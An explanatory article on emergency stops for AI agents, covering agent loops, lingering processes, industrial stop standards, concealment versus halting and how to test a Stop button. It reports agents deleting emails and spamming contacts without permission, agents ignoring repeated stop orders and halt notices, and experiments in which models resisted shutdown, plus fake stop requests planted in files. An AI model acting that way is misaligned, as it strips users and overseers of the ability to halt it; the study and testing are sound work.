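# Emergency stops for AI agents: halting computation and actions versus hiding output

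## What an AI agent runs on and what a stop has to reach

An emergency stop for an AI agent is a control that ends a running task, along with its spending and its effects on the outside world. Factory machines have long had such controls, usually a red button within the operator's reach. An agent is harder to stop because a single task may be running on several computers owned by different companies.

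An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (a mail service, a command line, a database) and act on the results. This software, called the harness, also carries out the tool calls and records the work so far. A run is one task in progress, including every model call, process and queued job that belongs to it. An effect is a change outside the run, such as a sent email, a payment or a deleted file.

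Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to email 400 customers about a late delivery. After about 60 emails have gone out, she sees that they give the wrong date and presses Stop. The text on her screen freezes and "cancelled" appears, but customers keep receiving the email for the next twenty minutes. The button stopped the text on her screen, but a script the agent had started is still working through the address list, and the company that delivers the shop's mail is still sending emails from its own queue.

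The example is invented, but similar things have happened. In February 2026 an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. She tried repeatedly to stop it remotely and failed, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* recounts that she had to switch off her Mac. Another OpenClaw user, the software engineer Chris Boyd, gave the agent access to iMessage. By his account in Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts.

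### One pass through the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness runs on the user's machine. It builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to a remote server, where the model generates a reply piece by piece. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

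In the shop's case, one pass looks like this:

1. The harness calls the model with the customer's details and the history of the run.
2. The model writes the email and requests the "send" tool.
3. The harness executes the request by passing the email to the mail company.
4. The mail company returns "accepted", the harness adds that to the history, and the next pass begins.

The model produces only text, and the effect comes at the third step. Stopping the model while it is still writing prevents that email, provided the harness also discards any tool request it has already received. After the third step, ending the model call does not affect that email.

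In normal operation the model's output determines when the loop ends. GitHub's *Agent loop* describes the harness of its Copilot agent as "purely mechanical" because it runs whatever tool the model has requested and then calls the model again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives "no limit" as the default for both the number of tool-use turns and the cost, so unless a developer sets a cap, the loop continues until the model finishes by itself. Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything between the user's message and the final answer, while Anthropic uses it to mean one round trip of model call and tool execution. A button that stops "the turn" could therefore cover hundreds of tool calls or just one.

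### What may still be alive when someone presses Stop

| What may be alive | In the email example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model generation | The next email, half written on a remote server | The model provider; the harness can close the connection or ask for cancellation |
| The harness | The loop that calls the model again after each email | Whoever runs the machine: the user for a local agent, the vendor for a hosted one |
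| Shell commands and their child processes | The script that works through the address list | The administrator of the machine, through its operating system |
| Subagents (further agents that the first one starts) | Two more loops, each with part of the list | The harness that started them |
| Queued retries and scheduled jobs | Failed emails due for another attempt; a reminder set for tomorrow | The operator of the queue or scheduler, often a cloud service |
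| Valid credentials | The key that lets a program send mail in the shop's name | The service that issued the key, and the shop's account administrator |
| Requests that other companies have accepted | Fifty emails in the mail company's outgoing queue | The mail company |

Some of this work is designed to continue after a stop. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Escape key interrupts the current response or tool call, but killing background subagents requires a separate key combination, pressed twice within three seconds, according to the shortcut table in Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Shell commands can also run in the background. When a foreground command reaches its time limit, Claude Code normally moves it to the background instead of stopping it, so a user who sees a timeout may reasonably but wrongly assume the command has ended. Background commands have no time limit in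 a local interactive session. Exiting Claude Code cleans up its background tasks, but moving the session itself to the background leaves them running.

Subagents add to what a stop has to reach because, as Anthropic notes, each one has its own tool access and sends its own model requests. When a run hits the spending cap in Anthropic's development kit, the harness blocks new subagents and stops those still running in the background.

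Closing a window may not stop an agent. A session started from the screen described in Anthropic's *Agent view* keeps running after the user closes that screen. Switching off the computer worked for Yue, presumably because the harness was running on it, but it would not stop what Anthropic calls a routine, which runs on a schedule in the cloud.

Tools can also run outside the harness's containment. Codex runs commands from its built-in shell tool in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from servers that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect tools to agents). Bolin says these tools must enforce their own guardrails. Killing everything inside the sandbox would therefore not stop an MCP server from finishing a job it had already received.

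Credentials are easy to overlook because they are not processes, but any surviving script or restarted harness can use a key while it remains valid. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) reports that in August 2026, testers of a personal assistant called Instinct complained that it had sent emails without consent and had continued to access inboxes after they revoked its access. This is also an AI-generated summary, and the monitor classed the case as a hazard because nobody had documented actual harm. TechTarget's guide for businesses includes credentials in its definition of a hard stop, which ends network connections and running containers and revokes the agent's API access and cryptographic keys.

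No control on the shop's side can reach the last row of the table on its own. Every effect has a commit point, after which the tool cannot undo the effect by itself. This point depends on the tool. If the mail company lets customers withdraw queued messages, an email commits when it leaves the queue for the recipient's server, and the shop may have several minutes to act. Otherwise, the email commits as soon as the company accepts it. After the commit point, the shop can only repair the damage, for instance by sending 400 corrections.

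### The industrial emergency stop

The idea of an emergency stop comes from industrial control. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) point to stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. They observe that in all of them the ability to halt a process lies outside the process, so the stop does not depend on its cooperation.

The international standard for these devices is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times, and that it override every other function in every operating mode. The person pressing the button should not have to weigh the consequences first. The stop must also create no new hazards, so part of the machine sometimes has to stay on. ISO mentions magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place by magnetism. If their power is cut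 while the piece is spinning, it may fly loose. The aim is therefore a safe state, in which the machine can do no further harm, even if some of it still has power.

A companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and that a risk assessment determines which. Category 2 is for ordinary production stops, and wenglor's *Stop Category* states that it may not be used in the event of danger.

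The categories carry over to agents fairly well. A category 0 stop would kill every process and revoke every key at once, which is fast but can leave a database half changed. A category 1 stop would block all new tool calls, let the database write in progress finish or roll back, and then kill the processes and revoke the keys. An ordinary Stop button in a chat window is closest to category 2, since the harness stays up, the credentials stay valid and the agent is ready for its next instruction. That is convenient for redirecting an agent, but it would not count as an emergency stop under the machinery standards.

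ISO also requires the stop to remain in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may take effect in the meantime. The reset must not start the machine. It only permits a restart, which takes a separate action, because the person resetting the stop may not know why a colleague pressed the button or whether someone is still reaching into the machine. For an agent, the equivalent danger is a harness that restarts with 340 unsent emails in its queue and resumes sending them. In Claude Code, by contrast, pressing Escape interrupts the current turn and then immediately sends any messages the user queued while the agent was busy, according to Anthropic's manual. This is sensible for a key meant to redirect the agent, but a user who mistakes it for an emergency stop may start new work by pressing it.

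### Where the analogy fails

The main difference is ownership. ISO expects an emergency stop to cover the whole machine unless there is a reason to divide it. For linked installations, guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, says the stop must also halt equipment upstream and downstream if leaving it running could be dangerous. A factory can comply because one firm usually owns the line and can wire it together. The shop owner does not own the model provider's servers, the mail company's queue or her customers' inboxes, and she cannot wire them to a stop.

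Specialists disagree about how much this matters. Hall interviewed Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation in September 2026 for *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Vermeer considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one almost impossible. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects to the kill-switch metaphor because it reduces many interconnected technologies to one switch. Baker's objection has more force for an agent with email access, because unplugging the cable would end the shop's script but the fifty emails in the mail company's queue would still go out.

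An operator can also usually tell whether a machine has stopped. ISO even asks designers to consider what people can see, hear and smell when they decide how much of a plant one button should cover. The user of an agent has only a screen, and the harness controls what appears on it. It therefore helps to keep four terms apart:

- A halt ends a run so that it computes nothing more, spends nothing more and causes no further effects.
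- A pause suspends a run, or one action in it, until a person decides.
- A cancellation is a request to end a run, or the status a system records after such a request, and work may continue despite either.
- Concealment withholds or discards a run's output while the run, its spending or its effects continue.

The shop owner wanted a halt. She got a cancellation on the screen and concealment behind it.

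### Levels of intervention and their owners

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the many levels at which a stop can act, from the chips and data centres that run a model up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, who need not be the technology's developer or owner. Each level also offers narrow and blunt actions, and the blunter ones cause more collateral damage. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can cut off one chip or the whole building.

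The right level depends on the incident. Against a malicious user of a commercial model, Ji and colleagues suggest blocking the user's network address, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. If an agent has escaped containment without its deployer's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader measures at once and coordination among those who control them. Before anyone orders a stop, Ji and colleagues recommend establishing where the incident originates, which intervention will halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify the result.

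The analysis is about public policy, but the same questions apply to the 400 emails. The model provider could suspend the shop's account, which would prevent new emails from being written, but the script would keep sending those already written. Switching off the computer would end a local script but leave the mail company's queue intact. The narrowest way to stop all the email is probably for the mail company to suspend sending from the shop's account and hold the queue, if it offers that control and the shop knows how to use it in time. The model would still be generating text at the shop's expense, so a full halt needs action by at least two owners. Evidence that the emails have stopped would come from the mail company's delivery log, because the shop owner's screen stopped showing activity long before the emails stopped.

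## Halting a run versus hiding its output, and how to test which has happened

Software can make a run look finished while part of it continues. The interface may stop displaying text, or the client may disconnect from a job that keeps running at the provider. A filter may remove text that the model has already generated, or the harness may discard a tool's result after the tool has acted. All four are forms of concealment, but they usually result from reasonable design choices, such as letting a long job survive a lost Wi-Fi connection, rather than an intention to deceive.

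| What happens | What still runs | Who pays | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface stops drawing text | The model call, and the whole agent loop if the harness never receives the signal | The holder of the provider account, for text nobody reads | A reply that breaks off |
| The client disconnects from a background job | Generation on the provider's servers | The account holder | A closed window or an error, and perhaps a finished answer later |
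| A filter removes generated text | Any tool that the run has already started | The account holder, including for the removed text | A gap, a notice, or text that appears and then vanishes |
| The harness discards a tool's result | The tool, until it finishes | Whoever bears the cost of the effect, such as a refund or a booking | "Cancelled", with no result |

### A frozen screen and a working model

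A web chat usually involves a page in the browser, an application server and a model provider. When the user presses Stop, the browser drops its connection to the server, but the server's connection to the provider may stay open. AI SDK's *Stopping Streams*, part of the manual for a toolkit for building such applications, explains that the developer can fix this by forwarding an "abort signal" from the user's request to the model call. Without it, the Stop button freezes the text while the model keeps generating output and sending it to the server. If the server also runs the harness, the loop can go on to call tools.

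Even a forwarded signal may have no effect, because providers treat a broken connection differently. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, lists how they respond. With OpenAI, Azure and Anthropic, among others, aborting a streamed reply immediately stops processing and billing. With AWS Bedrock, Google, Groq and Mistral, the model continues and the customer pays for the complete response. The same happens with any provider if the application did not request a streamed reply. The list covers requests sent through OpenRouter, so a customer who connects to a provider directly would need to check that provider's own terms. In a chat product that offers several models, the same stop button may therefore stop billing for one model but not another.

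### Disconnecting from a job

OpenAI offers a background mode for tasks that take several minutes. The job keeps running if the connection drops, and the developer can check its status from time to time or reconnect. To end it, the developer must send a separate cancel command. That command works only for background jobs, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*. An ordinary, synchronous response ends when the client closes the connection, so closing a laptop could stop a synchronous response but leave a background job running.

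The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) specification requires a tool server that communicates over the web to treat a client's disconnection as a cancellation of the request. A tool server running as a local program has no separate connection for each request, so the client has to send it an explicit cancellation notice. An agent may use all of these arrangements at once, so whoever builds its Stop button needs to know which applies to each connection.

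A cancel command can also fail after it appears to have worked. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, Jha (2025) described testing Microsoft's Azure service with a prompt expected to use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, the small pieces of text providers use to measure and bill a model's work. Jha cancelled the job within a second, and the status changed to "cancelled". A few minutes later, the same query returned "completed" along with the full response. A volunteer moderator, who does not speak for Microsoft, replied that cancellation is "best effort" and that a job already assigned to a machine may run to the end. This is one user's report from July 2025 about an older model, and the service may behave differently now, but testers still have good reason to check the status again after several minutes.

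The moderator also advised developers to keep their own record of cancelled jobs and discard any result that arrives later. That is sensible for a chat answer, since the user no longer wants it. But the late result is also evidence that the computation continued, and a developer who discards it without logging it can't use it to explain the bill.

### Filtering text after generation

A content filter checks a model's text for categories such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. By default, the service collects a chunk of text, checks it, and then releases it. In the asynchronous mode, it releases text immediately and checks it afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so a reader may see roughly 150 to 200 words before the stream stops. The application then has to remove those words from the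 screen itself. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice for Amazon Bedrock, where the asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information.

In both of Microsoft's modes, customers pay for the prompt and for all the text generated before the filter acted. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filter acts on a reply requested all at once, the application normally receives no text, only a marker that filtering took place. Customers can therefore pay as much for an empty reply as for a full one.

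### Discarding a tool's result

The fourth form is the most serious for an agent, and it can occur even when software follows the rules. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server that receives a cancellation request should stop work, free its resources and send no response. The server may ignore the request if the work cannot be cancelled or has already finished. The client should ignore any response that still arrives. The protocol's software kit for the Ruby programming language, for example, does not forcibly terminate tool code, so a long-running tool must check for a cancellation and end itself. If the tool runs to completion anyway, the server suppresses the response.

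For example, a harness might ask a tool to refund £200. The tool passes the request to a payment company, and then the user presses Stop. A second later the payment company confirms the refund. The tool returns "refund complete", but the server suppresses the message and the screen shows "cancelled". Every component followed the protocol, yet the money has moved and the user never sees the only message confirming the refund.

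### When hiding output is the right control

Harmful text in a chat does damage when somebody reads it. If a model writes instructions for self-harm and the filter holds them back, the reader is safe, even though the model computed the words and somebody paid for them. Hiding the output is then the right control, provided it happens before the text is displayed. Microsoft therefore recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools, where speed matters and the application can remove text afterwards. If the filter is out of service, Azure delivers the reply unfiltered with an error notice, so a developer who needs the protection has to check for that notice.

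An agent's important output goes to a program, the harness, which carries out tool requests whether or not any text reaches the screen. OpenAI's development kit for agents has checks called guardrails. Output guardrails examine the agent's final output, and the agent may have made dozens of tool calls by then. Input guardrails examine the user's request, but by default they run alongside the model to save time. OpenAI notes that the model may already have used tokens or run tools when one triggers. Developers can make the guardrail finish before the model starts, which OpenAI recommends when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high.

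Hiding an agent's output can add to the harm. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer and then writes an insulting message, and a filter removes the message. The employee sees an error, assumes nothing happened and runs the task again, so the agent pays a second refund. A filter can prevent an effect only if it examines the tool request and blocks it before the harness carries it out.

### Four promises about effects

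Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, has set out what a working stop should guarantee. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined the controls in six open-source agent frameworks and compared them with what an operator would reasonably assume from their names and manuals. None of the six met the full standard, which consists of four promises:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its effects that need approval takes place.
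2. An effect that a person has rejected never takes place.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, each effect takes place at most once.
4. After the caller (the person or program that started the run) has seen that it was cancelled or timed out, no further effect of the run lands.

Some frameworks resume a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If the step charged a customer's card and then paused for approval to send the receipt, it will charge the card again when someone approves.

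Khan infers these promises from vendors' documentation, such as a manual that describes a pause as a way to "pause graph execution" and wait for outside input. Vendors have not adopted them as a formal specification, so one could object that it never promised so much. Khan calls a shortfall a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what the software does, and he does not insist that every shortfall is a bug. The distinction matters little in practice to an operator who clicks "reject" on a payment that has already gone through.

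Khan judges all four promises at the commit point. An earlier point would be too strict, because composing an email that never leaves the machine harms nobody, and a control that blocks it at the last moment has worked. A later point would measure the wrong system, because an email may reach a customer's inbox minutes after the sender handed it over, for reasons the agent's operator cannot influence. Using the commit point also makes each trial easy to judge, since the effect either passed that point after the stop or it did not.

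The 400 emails show why it matters where this point is set. Each email that the script handed to the mail company after "cancelled" appeared on the owner's screen is a breach of the fourth promise. The fifty already in the company's outgoing queue count as late only if the shop could still have withdrawn them. Otherwise they were committed before the stop, even though customers received them afterwards.

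### What the promises leave out

A run could meet all four promises and still keep computing long after a stop. Khan acknowledges that a tool may keep computing after a cancellation, and the external gate he proposes blocks late effects but does not end the computation. The promises also do not limit spending. This reference therefore also requires that a halted run incur no new charges after the stop and have no processes alive after a stated number of seconds.

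The fourth promise takes effect only when the caller sees the stop, so a harness could satisfy it by waiting until all the work has finished and then reporting "cancelled". Khan found something close to this in one framework, which passed the strict test even though it reported a timeout only after the overdue work had finished and taken effect. A tester should therefore also measure stop latency, the time from the order to stop until the last effect or unit of spending.

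By design, the promises also do not require anyone to reverse effects that have already occurred, or require every waiting action to get a decision eventually. An approval request can therefore go unanswered forever without breaking any of them.

### Khan's probes

To check the promises, Khan wrote the smallest program that could break each one. The programs contain no language model, because the controls belong to the framework and a model would only add randomness. An effect is a line that the program adds to a log. Khan decided before each probe what would count as a violation, so the result is either yes or no. In the cancellation probe, for example, a tool starts work on a separate thread and Khan's program cancels the run. The probe fails if a line is added to the log after the caller receives the cancellation.

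Because a log line inside the same program is a modest effect, Khan also built a demonstration in which the tool sent a real web request to a separate local address while the run waited for approval. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the operator's rejection. That interval came from the test script, and a human would normally take longer to decide.

### A stop test for a finished product

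Someone judging a finished product usually cannot remove the model or look inside the harness, but can adapt the same method:

1. **Fix the failure condition in writing.** For example: "Any entry from this run that reaches the log after the screen shows 'stopped' is a failure." Set the number of trials and the waiting time as well, so that nobody can later excuse a late entry as a slow network.
2. **Build a harmless tool.** It waits 20 seconds and then sends a numbered message, with the run's identifier, to a log on a machine that the harness does not control.
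3. **Press Stop while the tool is waiting.** Send one marker to the same log when pressing the button and another when the interface reports the stop. All the times then come from one clock.
4. **Wait longer than the longest tool timeout, including retries.** A tool with a ten-minute limit and three retries needs more than 40 minutes.
5. **Count late entries in the outside log.** The agent's own account of what it did is not evidence here.
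6. **Repeat with the stop at other moments.** An essay on agent cancellation at tianpan.co recommends stopping between steps, during a tool call, and after a tool has acted but before its result reaches the agent. Each follows a different path through the code.

The longest timeout can be hard to find. A reply in a Google developer forum thread about the coding tool Antigravity gives the default limit as 30 seconds but adds that users' own extensions can set other limits. As the previous section noted, background commands in a local Claude Code session have no time limit, so no waiting period is long enough and the tester has to look for the processes directly.

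When Khan tested a workflow engine, he limited each action to one attempt so that an automatic retry could not produce an effect and distort the result. That helps an engineer locate a fault, but a buyer should leave retries on during the test, because they will be on in daily use.

The outside log covers only effects. The two conditions on computing and spending need separate checks after the waiting period:

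- **Token meters.** Compare the provider's usage record at the moment of the stop with the record at the end of the wait. The application's own count may be missing. On one of OpenRouter's interfaces, the usage figure arrives in the last piece of the stream, which a client that has disconnected will not receive. The reply's header contains an identifier that can help to trace the request.
- **Background jobs.** Ask for the status immediately and again several minutes later, in case "cancelled" turns into "completed" as it did for Jha.
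- **Child processes.** List the processes on every machine the run used, including those that a shell command started in turn.
- **Queues and schedules.** Look for waiting retries and future jobs that carry the run's identifier.
- **Credentials.** Check the issuer's log for any use of the run's keys after the stop. Then try a harmless request with the same key, which should fail.

The test also needs checking, for example by running it against a dummy Stop button that only freezes the screen. If the dummy passes, the test is useless. Khan did something similar by deliberately introducing five faults into the software for his gate. One set of checks caught four. The fifth appeared only when a decision and a cancellation arrived at the same time, and a separate check for such collisions caught it. Some trials should therefore include a Stop that coincides with another event, such as a colleague's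 approval.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the tester runs 300 trials and finds no late effects. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three gives the same result more quickly. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, which here is 3/300, or 1%.

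Khan reports 1.3% for the same result because he uses the Wilson interval. With no failures, its upper end is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 3.84/303.84, or 1.26%. Most of the difference arises because the Wilson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Either figure is acceptable if the tester names the method.

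Even with a bound of 1%, a service whose users press Stop 10,000 times a year could produce 100 stops with late effects. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A failed trial is much more informative than a clean one, since one confirmed late effect shows that the stop does not keep the fourth promise.

The number of trials can also mislead, because only trials in which something could have gone wrong count. Khan gave each of four models 300 runs with every effect passing through his gate, and no effect escaped during an approval pause. But one of the models, from DeepSeek, never produced the combination of tool calls that causes the problem, so its 300 runs did not test the gate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the combination in 26 runs. For that model, Khan's upper bound of 1.3% is correct as a rate across all runs, but the upper bound across the 26 runs that tested the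 gate is about 11%. Similarly, a stop test should not count trials in which the tool had already finished when the tester pressed the button.

Varying the trials matters as much as repeating them. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for one framework and found that whether an effect happened during the pause depended entirely on its position relative to the approval request. All 577 effects that ran in parallel with the request, in the same step, happened during the pause, and none of the 331 due in later steps did. Someone who ran 300 trials with an effect in a later step would have given a perfect score to a framework that fails every time the effect runs in parallel. Tools need varying too, because Khan found that in some cases a tool stopped cleanly when written in one programming style but left an orphan, meaning work that continues after the cancellation, when it ran on a separate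 thread. The 1% bound therefore holds only for the tools, timings and load in the test.

### What an honest interface reports

"Stopped" is a poor status because it merges events that happen at different times. The Model Context Protocol recommends that interfaces indicate when somebody has requested a cancellation, which a program can know immediately. Later statuses need evidence from other systems. The following wording keeps them apart:

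| Status | When the interface may show it | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requested | As soon as the system has recorded the order | Anything, including new actions |
| No new actions | When the loop has ended and the tools refuse further requests from the run | Actions already under way can finish, and costs can rise |
| Processes ended | When checks find no live process, model call or queued job | Requests that other companies have accepted can still take effect |
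| Outcome known | When the receiving system has confirmed what happened to each action in flight | Nothing more from this run |
| Outcome unknown | When the receiving system has not confirmed, or cannot | The action may have happened or may still happen |

"Outcome unknown" can be a lasting state. If the connection closes after the harness has sent a payment request, the harness cannot tell whether the payment company acted on it. The Model Context Protocol warns that a cancellation may reach a server after the work is complete, and the rule against responding to a cancelled request then keeps the result from the client. Showing "cancelled" or "failed" in that situation is a guess, and "failed" may lead the user to pay again.

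The essay at tianpan.co argues that the screen after a stop should list what the agent has done, what the stop interrupted, what is still in progress and what the user can undo. For this, the harness has to log every tool call before issuing it, with an identifier that the receiving company will recognise. A record kept only in the model's conversation history is unreliable because it can disappear in a crash and contains only the agent's own account of what happened.

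An interface can accurately report that a stop request is pending without giving the user a working way to stop the run. In the Antigravity forum thread *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu describes typing a request to stop while a command was running. The screen displayed the message "executor has not processed the previous input yet". This was accurate, but the user found no button to end the command, and a forum reply suggested closing the whole application to kill its processes.

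A useful screen for the shop owner might have read: "Stop requested 14:02:10. No new actions since 14:02:11. Processes ended 14:02:40. 60 emails delivered, 50 waiting at the mail company, 289 not sent, 1 unknown." She would have known within a minute to call the mail company about the 50 waiting emails, and she could have given it the identifier of the one email whose status the harness could not determine.

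## Why telling the agent to stop is not enough

Many users try to stop an agent by typing "stop" into the conversation. The message is added to the prompt, and the model may follow it or carry on. An enforced stop takes effect whatever the model writes, because the harness, the operating system or an outside service will not carry out anything more.

Summer Yue tried both in February 2026. She had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. A screenshot on the blog of Willison (2026) shows the agent deleting email in bulk while she asks, at 6:00 pm, what it is doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to her Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes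 her telling the agent afterwards that she could not get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". In ICAEW's retelling, she switched off the computer instead.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can read at once. Her real inbox was much larger than the one she had practised on, and she said compaction had removed her instruction to wait. That would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she told the agent to stop three times. Some harnesses hold new messages until the current turn ends, so the model may not have received her orders in time. It may also have received them and carried on. The screenshot does not show which happened, and Yue could not have told from her phone.

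An enforced stop works in either case because it acts on the program that carries out the model's requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that this program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as closing an account will stop it.

### A stop request from the server

A version of Yue's problem arises on servers. An agent usually logs in with a person's credentials, so the server cannot distinguish the agent from the person and has no standard way to ask only the agent to leave. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard request called the Recuse Signal, a line of text in a fixed format followed by an explanation in plain English. The server can show a "deny" notice at login, asking agents to stay out, or add a "halt" notice to a command's output while the agent is working. The signal is modeled on robots.txt, the file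 websites use to ask automated crawlers to keep away from certain pages. Like robots.txt, it relies on cooperation, and Munirathinam does not present it as a security barrier.

To test the deny notice, Munirathinam asked five models to log in to a server and check its free disk space, with 20 trials each. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o withdrew 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in only three trials and never withdrew. Without the notice, the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 trials, so the notice caused the withdrawals. The notice was also easy to override. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its instructions included a claim that the server's owner had authorised the check. That may be the right behaviour if the claim is true, but the model could not verify it.

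The halt notice did much worse. Munirathinam gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a harmless server health check that took several commands, and sent the notice after the first or second. In half of the 40 trials the notice arrived in the command's output, and in the other half as a message in the conversation. Neither model stopped in any trial. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the job.

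The channel affected only whether the models acknowledged the halt. They never mentioned it when it appeared in the command output, but they acknowledged it in all 20 trials when it arrived as a message, typically after finishing the work.

These two models are old, and the result does not extend to every model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. In the login test, by contrast, GPT-4o mini always withdrew and Gemini did so only about half the time. Whether a model stays out of a system is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stop once it has started.

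Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop out of the model. A small addition to the harness scanned each tool result for the halt line and ended the loop when it found one. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models, with no false alarms in 60 trials without a halt. When the same models had to stop by themselves, they did so in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini. The perfect score shows only that the harness code worked, since the harness never gave the model a chance to continue.

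The interceptor can stop only the loop it is built into, so it would not have stopped the shop's mailing script once that was running separately. It also reacts to text in tool results, so anyone who can insert the halt line into a file the agent reads can stop the agent.

### Models that interfere with a shutdown

In these trials the models merely carried on, but in experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI systems, some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiments in detail. Palisade asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4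 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. When the user's message told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the models were also told to comply even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown should override literally everything else.

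According to Perez, most models also became more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers moved the instruction to allow it into the system prompt. This was unexpected because the system prompt contains the model's standing instructions, which should outrank anything the user types, and developers normally put their most important rules there. Perez concludes that even a firm instruction is only one of the factors that determine what the model does.

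Some researchers think the models resisted because they have something like a drive to preserve themselves. Others think the experimenters had given the models two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, without making clear which took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation by stating the priority and telling three models exactly how to comply. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared completely. The models still did not resist when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is where a survival drive should have shown most strongly.

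A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot in December 2025 repeated part of this work with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's original instructions, compared with Palisade's reported 23.4%. It never resisted in 100 runs under instructions modelled on DeepMind's. By the rule of three, that result puts the upper bound on the true resistance rate at about 3%, so the improvement is real, although the project tested only one model.

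Thorstad gives other reasons for caution. The experiments used only one kind of task, nobody stood to be seriously harmed in it, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified. Perez adds that in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, shutdown resistance occurred in only about 16% of cases.

Even without a survival drive, however, a capable agent may resist shutdown to finish its work, because keeping running helps it achieve almost any goal. On this view, the DeepMind instructions worked because they changed which goal had priority, and an agent could still resist in situations where nobody had thought to set the priority. The concern depends on whether clear wording in one situation will carry over to others, which a single set of maths problems cannot show.

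To the person pressing Stop, what the agent does matters more than why it does it. If the agent is confused, better instructions will help, but someone watching her inbox disappear is unlikely to set out her priorities carefully.

### Current models, and how they know who is asking

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. They took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The six versions of the request ranged from "Stop now, please" to a notice that the run had used 95% of its token budget and must end immediately.

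In one set of trials, the stop request arrived as plain text, and the model could not check who had sent it. In another, the instructions named a trusted operator, and the harness offered a tool for verifying the operator's digital signature. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during a task. An agent should ignore these, since otherwise anyone who can edit a file it reads can shut it down. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

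| Model | Did not stop when asked, no way to verify | Did not stop when asked, verification available | Stopped by a fake request, out of 32 |
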